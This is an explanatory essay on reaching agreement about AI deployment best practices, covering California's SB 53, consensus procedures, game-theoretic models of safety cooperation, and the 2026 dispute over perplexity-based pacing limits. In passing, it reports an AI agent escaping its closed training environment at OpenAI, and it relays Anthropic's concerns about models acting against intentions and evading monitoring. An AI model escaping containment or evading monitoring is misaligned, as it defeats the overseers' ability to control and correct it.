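# How industry, researchers and the public can agree on best practices for deploying AI

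## What it means to agree on a best practice for AI

Deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system covers both a developer's release of the system and the later decision of a hospital, bank or school to use it in its own work. A best practice for deployment is a specific way of doing either that informed parties recommend over the known alternatives, stated precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it was followed. For example, "Release AI responsibly" is too vague to check. "Publish the results of safety tests on or before the day of release" is easier to check, but it doesn't specify which tests or how much of the results to publish.

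Companies, researchers and civil society groups have tried since about 2016 to agree on best practices for AI, and have found it easier to agree on broad aims than on specific duties. They also need to agree on what counts as deployment. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, defines it narrowly (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA archive). Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outside tester access does not count, and neither does the company's own use of the model. Excluding internal use leaves out a lot now that developers use their models to help build the next ones, as Anthropic describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

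### From principle to law

Six kinds of text recur in AI governance, and readers can easily confuse them because the same sentence may appear in all six. They differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that doesn't follow them.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What follows from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Anyone: a company, a conference, a government | Criticism at most; a general aim such as "fairness" makes a breach hard to show |
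| Best practice | Practitioners and researchers, often together with civil society | Loss of standing among peers; sometimes evidence of carelessness in a lawsuit |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that makes the promise, sometimes with a government | Public embarrassment, and pressure for a law |
| Code of practice | Experts and interested parties, usually at a government's request | A signatory loses a ready way of showing that it meets the legal duty behind the code |
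| Technical standard | A recognised standards organisation, under published rules | Loss of a certificate or a contract, where a buyer or a law demands the standard |
| Law | A legislature | Fines, court orders and other penalties |

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to run internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the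 auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the signatories to keep it. They left open the possibility that the steps might later become law.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, but the duties it explains come from the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets them.

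A practice can move from one row of the table to another. In SB 53, the California legislature found that publishing a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, was already an industry best practice among major developers. It also found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, so it made the practice compulsory for the large ones. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something outsiders can monitor and enforce.

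The law also requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so the legislature left it to others to agree on what those are. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. Each company therefore writes much of the text that the state will hold it to, which gives it a reason to write vaguely.

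### What counts as consensus

Standards organisations have had to define agreement carefully so they know when a text is finished. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (*consensus*, in the IEC's online vocabulary Electropedia, 2013). Under this definition, the process must seek to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but the agreement need not be unanimous.

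Under this definition, an objection does not prevent consensus if the objector drops it, if it concerns a minor point, or if it comes from someone without an important stake. Someone has to make these judgements, and for AI the difficult one is who has an important stake. The few companies building frontier models are clearly an important part of the concerned interests. Whether a translators' union or a residents' group near a data centre also counts depends largely on who runs the process.

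Unanimity would avoid that judgement by giving everyone a veto, but the company with the most to lose from a rule would be the most likely to use it. Some bodies soften the requirement. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, sometimes lets a proposal pass with up to two members against, a rule that its *Overcoming Challenges* calls "unanimity minus two". Hill (2015) explained in *Paragraph on "Consensus"* that a chair at the United Nations proposes a text and declares consensus if nobody formally objects. This is quick, but a delegate may stay silent only to avoid being the one who blocked the text.

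A majority vote removes the veto, but it needs a list of voters, and the majority can win without answering the minority's objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, rejected voting for both reasons and works by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) recommends that the chair of a working group ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than whether everyone likes it, and then ask for reasons. The group then either changes the proposal or explains why the objection does not justify a change. If the chair judges that the group has truly considered the objection, the work goes ahead even if the objector is still unsatisfied, though the objector may appeal.

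Resnick tests the idea on two extreme cases. In the first, a few members of a group of more than a hundred warn that a protocol will cause network congestion. Nobody replies, and a hundred people then write that the document is ready. The group lacks even rough consensus because it has ignored the objection. In the second case, half a dozen experts choose a well-understood algorithm and explain to one dissenter why they prefer it to the dissenter's own. The dissenter recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues and some from sales and marketing, who post their support but cannot answer the chair's questions. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the experts' choice.

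Resnick also does not count two common kinds of settlement as agreement. In one, a minority gives up because it is tired of arguing. In the other, the two sides trade, each dropping its objection to the other's bad idea. Both leave a known fault in the text.

This standard is useful for AI, where a rich company can easily recruit supporters and a small group may have noticed the real problem. However, technical judgement can't settle every objection to AI. An IETF chair can rely on it because the participants all want a network that works. But suppose an illustrators' association objects to an image generator because its members will lose their living. The developer may accurately forecast new jobs elsewhere, and the illustrators may believe the forecast and still object.

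### Who has to agree

Industry holds most of the facts, because developers know what data and computing power went into a model, how it performed in internal tests and what went wrong in use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures on how well its models predict text and remarked that companies rarely share such data.

Even an invited outsider may be unable to share what it learns. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public knows about the redactions because METR had secured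 the right to disclose that they took place.

Companies want revenue, freedom to decide when to release, and some assurance that a rival will not profit by skipping a precaution they pay for. They can withhold information and access to their models, and they can refuse to sign agreements. They do not act as a bloc. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed founding such a body, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

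Researchers know how to test a model and where the tests mislead. Most want more access than they get and the freedom to publish what they find. They can refuse to endorse a practice, and those who work for developers can also resign. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) mentions two workers who had resigned from major developers over the risks. Researchers are hard to separate from industry because many of the people best able to judge a company's safety practices work for that company.

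The public knows what AI does in particular offices, classrooms and clinics, which developers and researchers don't see well from outside. People want different things from it. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centres has lifted the stock market and, with it, the savings of higher-income Americans, while the centres have provoked grassroots opposition from supporters of both parties in the places where companies build them. That opposition also shows that the public can withhold its support. Communities that cannot inspect a model can still fight a building permit, and their members can buy from other companies and vote for other candidates.

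### The first attempts

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 so that companies and outside groups could work together on best practices. The Partnership has nearly 100 partners from industry, universities, civil society and the media, according to its *Our Approach*.

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered leading figures from universities and industry at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed views from existing reports into a list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups reworked the wording, sometimes writing several versions of one principle. The organisers then ran a final survey on each version and kept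 the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

That is a very high figure, but it only counts people. It doesn't show whether anyone answered the other 10%, which was Resnick's question. The 90% also didn't all mean the same thing. One principle, "Capability Caution", advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed it and agreed with it as a scientist, but worried that it suggested superhuman AI was imminent and so distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that, so the two would spend a safety budget quite differently.

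*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents setting out ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them issued after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one, though the search may have favoured documents in English, a limitation noted in the paper.

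No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Even where documents shared a principle, Jobin and colleagues found disagreement about what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, developers who gather larger and more varied data to reduce bias will find it harder to give individuals control over their own data.

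The documents also covered harm more than benefit. Only 41 of the 84 mentioned benefit, and few defined it. Company authors tended to write about benefits to customers, while others named "everyone", "humanity", society, the planet, and in one case "all sentient creatures". Only 6 documents raised solidarity, which covered calls for a strong safety net and a wider sharing of AI's gains. Calling deployment "beneficial" therefore raises the question of who gains, which a practice may leave unanswered even if it prevents every listed harm.

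### Making "be transparent" checkable

Transparency had the widest support of any principle, so it is a fair test of how much agreement remains when the wording becomes more specific. A checkable version, condensed from SB 53, might require a large developer to publish a report on its website on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. The report would give the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Each part of this requirement rules out something that supporters of the principle wanted.

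Agreeing on transparency first requires choosing which document to produce. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's software turned her down and a security researcher who wants to know whether a model can write malware are both asking for transparency, but one report will not serve them both. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read differed on what organisations should disclose: source code, use of data, the limitations of their systems, investments in AI, or who was responsible for it. California also requires more than one kind of disclosure. Besides SB 53, a separate state law makes developers of generative AI post documentation about their training data, according to the official digest of SB 53 on CalMatters.

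People also disagree about what developers should disclose. Every frontier developer must list details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and few would object to that. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The report therefore offers little to people who backed transparency in order to expose discrimination. Each developer also sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, a 2024 bill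 the governor vetoed.

The public can read the report, but the company may cut trade secrets and material that bears on security if it describes and justifies the cuts as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full version for five years. Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go only to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and are exempt from the state's public records law. A company can defend this arrangement on security grounds, but for someone who values transparency because it lets citizens take part in decisions, the arrangement defeats most of the purpose.

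The timing of a report matters because it affects what the report can be used for. SB 53 allows developers to publish the report at the same time as they release the model, which is early enough for a customer deciding whether to use the model but too late for a critic who hoped to argue against releasing it. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the legislature did not define "material modification".

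The last question is which models the duty covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later stages of training such as fine-tuning. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, some of which had advanced the frontier, used fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, it owed no SB 53 report on those models, however capable they were. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the threshold, and it has to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify whether a model exceeds it.

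## Finding out why the parties disagree

Two developers may reject the same practice for different reasons, so a response that wins over one may not win over the other. Suppose a civil society group proposes that developers give outside evaluators 30 days with each new model before release. One developer objects that evaluators find nearly every serious fault in the first week. This is a factual claim, which the parties could settle by letting evaluators work on several models for 30 days and recording when each fault is found.

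Evidence won't settle how much delay people should accept for a given reduction in risk. A patients' group that wants a new diagnostic tool quickly and a group that fears a biological attack may believe the same estimates and still weigh them differently. This is a disagreement about values, and it calls for deliberation, in which each side explains its reasons and both look for a plan they could accept, such as early access for hospitals while the tests continue. If they can't find one, someone with authority has to decide.

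Another developer may accept the estimates and the delay in principle, but refuse to wait because a rival would use the 30 days to take its customers. Further tests and discussion would not resolve this objection. The developer needs a different incentive, such as a rule that makes the rival wait as well.

Most objections mix technical and commercial reasons, and companies have a reason to disguise the commercial ones, because "this is technically impossible" is easier to defend in public than "this would cost us sales". Whoever runs the process can separate the two by asking conditional questions. One is whether the company would accept the practice if every competitor had to follow it. If it would, competition is probably the obstacle. Another is whether the company would accept the practice if a trial showed that evaluators were still finding serious faults in the third week. If it would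 not, its objection probably doesn't depend on its claim that one week of testing is enough.

Companies can answer such questions insincerely, so it helps to compare their answers with what they fund. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, on a set of policy ideas from OpenAI. Calvin welcomed the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, but also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

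### Why a company may refuse a practice it wants

A simple game shows how two companies can agree on facts and values and still not adopt a practice. Companies A and B each decide whether to adopt a costly practice, such as the 30-day test. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to A, and the second is what it is worth to B.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
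| **A does not adopt** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 by not adopting. If B doesn't adopt, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by not adopting. Either way A does better by 1 if it skips the practice, and B faces the same choice. So neither adopts, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would gain by not adopting even if it were certain that B would adopt.

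Now suppose that customers notice when only one company skips the tests, and that enough of them leave to lower its payoff from 4 to 2. A now does better by adopting if B adopts (3 against 2), and by not adopting if B doesn't (1 against 0). The game has two stable outcomes, both adopting and neither adopting, since in each, either company would do worse by changing course alone.

Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B adopting. Adopting is worth 3*p* to A on average, because A gets 3 if B adopts and 0 otherwise. Not adopting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A therefore adopts when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/2.

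In this version, public promises and visible first steps become useful because they can push *p* over the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. A rival's promise to follow should raise *p* somewhat, though less than seeing evaluators at work in its offices would.

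A regulator can also change the original game by fining companies that don't adopt the practice. If the fine is *F* and the regulator detects a breach with probability *d*, a company that skips the practice loses *dF* on average. If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 − *dF* by not adopting. If B doesn't adopt, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 − *dF* by not adopting. A therefore does better by adopting, whatever B does, when *dF* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine must exceed 10.

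The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Even if California detected every breach, a developer could still profit from one that earned it more than that. Being first to market with a frontier model is probably worth far more to a large developer, so the law must also rely on damage to reputation, or on the attorney general counting many violations.

The game is a simplification. There are more than two frontier developers, and if a single holdout can undermine a practice for everyone, *p* becomes the probability that every rival adopts it. If a company thinks each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of adopting, the chance that all five will is only about 33%. However, companies release models repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival's breach in their next release, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

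The public isn't a player in the game, and the payoffs count only what companies gain. Two companies that want to raise prices together face much the same payoff table, but in that case the public is better off if they fail to cooperate. This is why competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied this kind of game to AI companies. All three researchers were at OpenAI at the time. They define cooperating as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. They identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. The table below applies each factor to the version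 of the game in which customers punish a lone non-adopter.

| Factor | Change in the game | A adopts when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: A is more confident that B will adopt | *p* rises and the payoffs stay the same | 1/2 |
| Shared upside: adoption by both is worth more | 3 rises to 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure: a lone adopter loses less | 0 rises to 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage: a lone non-adopter gains less | 2 falls to 1 | 1/3 |
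| Shared downside: adoption by neither is worth less | 1 falls to 1/2 | 1/3 |

Raising the payoff for adopting alone by half a unit lowers the threshold as much as raising the payoff for joint adoption by a whole unit. If a company thinks its rival has a one-in-three chance of adopting, it considers adopting alone twice as likely as adopting together, so it gives the payoff for adopting alone twice the weight. Where trust is low, a scheme that protects the first company to adopt should therefore achieve more than an equal reward that arrives only once everyone has adopted. One such scheme is a government contract open only to companies that run the tests.

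Companies feel this exposure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Askell and colleagues propose four ways to strengthen the factors that favor cooperation. People can correct mistaken beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict. Companies can work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight, and support rewards or penalties for safety. On openness, Askell and colleagues recommend that the parties take small steps in turn, so that no party ever stands to gain much by breaking the arrangement.

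They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers, and even developers struggle to measure the risks. The version of the game in which customers punish a lone non-adopter therefore assumes that customers can see the breach, which they often can't yet. This is a practical argument for the publication duties in laws such as SB 53.

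Askell and colleagues raise some of the best objections to their own analysis. The race depends on an advantage in being first, which may be small or absent because a later company can copy the leader's research and watch how regulators and buyers react. They say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also admit that companies cooperate to varying degrees, may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and often can't tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

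A company can also use the race as an excuse. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News listed the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown as competition at home and abroad, profit, and pushback from President Trump, but noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while its safety work continued. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would slow down if its rivals did or only says it would. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make that true.

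### Who gains from which rule

The companies in the game are identical, but in the real industry the same practice can cost one business much more than another. A closed developer keeps its model on its own servers and sells access, whereas an open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. The table lists the commercial incentives that each business model creates, though a company's actual position may differ.

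| Business | Has reason to favour | Has reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Monitoring of users and withdrawal of unsafe models, which it can do from its own servers | Disclosure of training methods that rivals could copy |
| Open-weight developer | Testing and documentation before release | Duties to monitor users or recall a model, which it can't carry out once others have copies |
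| Chip maker | Rules on how people use finished models | Limits on training or computing power, which would reduce sales |
| Deployer, such as a bank or hospital | Detailed documentation, and liability for the developer | Duties to test or explain a model that it can't inspect |
| New entrant | Exemptions for small companies and shared testing tools | Fixed costs, such as a yearly audit |

Meta has published open-weight models, and Nvidia sells chips. Both have opposed the standards body that three developers of mainly closed models are discussing, as this map would predict. The map is less useful for predicting the positions of companies that fit several rows. Google designs chips, sells access to closed models, publishes open-weight ones and deploys AI in its own products, so a rule may help one part of the company and hurt another.

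Disagreements between large companies and entrants need particular care because a large company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose that an annual audit costs every developer $10 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while an entrant with revenue of $20 million spends 50%. If the entrant closes and its customers bring the large company an extra $15 million in profit, the large company ends up $5 million better off than without the rule. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A rule can also favor some companies by requiring something their rivals cannot do. For example, a duty to monitor every user would cost a closed developer some money but would shut out open-weight developers entirely.

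A large company may profit from such a rule and also sincerely believe in it, so arguing about its motives rarely helps. It is more useful to ask whether a cheaper design would protect people equally well. For example, audit fees could rise with revenue, or a public body could pay for the first audit. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, which spares new companies but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

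OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for shared standards among frontier developers and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", but recommends minimal additional regulation for most developers and open-source models. That recommendation counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to burden small rivals. However, in the same passage OpenAI also asks for light treatment of "almost all deployments of today's technology", which would have covered most of its own products, and opposes a patchwork of 50 state laws.

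### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies acknowledge the problem of the lone adopter in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

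The framework also covers the possibility that another developer releases a model at the High level, or at the more serious "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards that it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
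- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause rests on marginal risk, the harm that OpenAI's model would add to what is already possible. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to give it. Meanwhile, its stricter safeguards may delay releases and block some legitimate requests, which could drive customers to the less careful company. The clause may also discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since the rival can expect to lose part of its advantage once OpenAI loosens its own in response. In repeated games, players often do better by cooperating only as long as others do.

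One argument against it is that OpenAI would judge the effect on overall risk while having a commercial stake in the answer. Confirming what a rival does is also difficult, because some of the most important safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, operate inside the rival's company. Marginal risk can also be larger than it looks. If a poorly protected model has few users or takes skill to run, offering the same help through a popular product can still cause harm.

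The third condition sets a minimum that depends on what rivals do. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 9 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. Two companies that both followed such a clause could not keep lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, since each would have to stay above the other, but one careless company outside the arrangement could lead both to lower theirs. A fixed minimum that applied regardless of what rivals do would limit the damage, and an outside body could decide whether the conditions are met.

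A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions in another way. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this routine judgement, so outsiders may never learn how much the baseline risk influenced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, focuses on a broader weakness, the level of assurance that OpenAI must reach, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". When OpenAI later published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

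Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic is now more candid about what it is willing to do alone, but the safeguards it only recommends will not protect anyone until other companies agree to them.

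### The dispute over a common yardstick

Companies that want to wait for one another need a shared measure of how far each has gone. Computing power, the obvious candidate, is unreliable because developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with less of it, which is how most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below California's threshold. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). The paper included OpenAI's own scores, although these would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

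Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

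Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Lower scores are better. Developers measure this after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and call log-perplexity the "pretraining loss". Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, comes afterwards.

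Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin, and argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind.

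OpenAI's figures covered 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on text from its own codebase, so other developers can't simply run their models on the same test.

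Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported these drawbacks, with Kaplan's figures, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement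 learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and outsiders have begun to supply evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that when perplexity stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. That supports Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, but halving the pace would still be a large effect. The true effect might be smaller, because companies would probably put more money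 into the kinds of training that the limit didn't restrict.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would look very weak and pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was a trick or a legitimate design choice. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using, so a company that later left the agreement could catch up very quickly.

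The problem of comparing companies looks easier to solve. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on a developer's training data and on how it divides text into tokens, and suggests starting with the changes between one company's successive models. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the frontier companies.

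Companies could favour the measure that restricts them least. A limit on pretraining, for example, would least restrict the company that gains most from reinforcement learning, while a limit on final capability would remove that advantage. Comparable figures would let outsiders check for this bias. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, instead propose limiting the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but examples from Kaplan and from Larsen and colleagues suggest that it would probably not meet the first requirement unless auditors could inspect the training.

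The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity and acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to keep loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. They could settle much of their remaining disagreement by testing the combined measures on past models.

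Tests can't show where to set the first limit, because that depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits of more capable AI. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure, and said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party judged disputes, but Pachocki's proposal did not name a third party.

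## Choosing who convenes the work and who takes part

Before companies can agree on common limits, someone has to invite the participants, run the meetings and keep the draft. The decisions this convener makes before anyone discusses AI affect whose objections reach the final text.

### What a convener has to decide

A convener needs money for staff, research and travel. Companies can provide it for years, and a company that pays is more likely to send senior people. However, a convener that depends on companies has a reason to avoid publishing texts they dislike. If five companies each provide a tenth of a forum's income, the forum loses 10% of its budget if one leaves and half if all five do. Foundations and governments have no products to protect, but they have their own priorities, and a government may withdraw its money after an election.

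It is hard to divide seats fairly. Suppose a board has six directors from companies and six from non-profits. If the company directors vote together, they need only one non-profit director to reach a majority of seven. Requiring a majority within each group would mean they needed four, but it would also let any three directors from one group block a text. Equal seats also don't give members equal capacity to do the work. A large company can put several people on a draft full time, while a small charity may have one person following a dozen such processes.

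Confidential talks let a company admit that a safeguard failed without disclosing it to rivals and reporters. They also hide who asked for weaker requirements. A convener can keep the talks private and still publish its drafts, the comments it receives and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

The convener also has to decide whether members must adopt the result. A requirement gives companies a reason to weaken the text or stay away, but without one the group may write a strong text that nobody follows. One compromise is to let many organisations join the discussion and keep a separate list of those that promise to follow the result.

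Finally, participants who lose an argument may want to publish their objections alongside the agreed text. Publishing objections makes the agreement look weaker, and some participants may prefer writing a dissent to looking for a compromise. But it shows readers where participants disagree. Without this option, a member who disagrees has to object on its own or resign from the forum.

### The Partnership on AI's rules

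The Partnership on AI has been trying out answers to these questions for ten years. Its founding companies and Apple initially supported it with multi-year grants, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Each company that joins makes an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as gifts towards general running costs, and donors can't reserve this money for a particular project. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The directors approve the overall research strategy and all new members, but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

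These rules protect a project once it has begun, but they do less to protect topics that companies would rather avoid. Half of the board that approves the strategy comes from companies. The Partnership on AI's *How We Work* also lists partners' commitment ("e.g. funding, engagement") among the criteria for taking on a line of work. Other criteria favour subjects where people risk harm if nobody acts, so companies don't control the agenda. But a topic that no company will fund or staff starts at a disadvantage.

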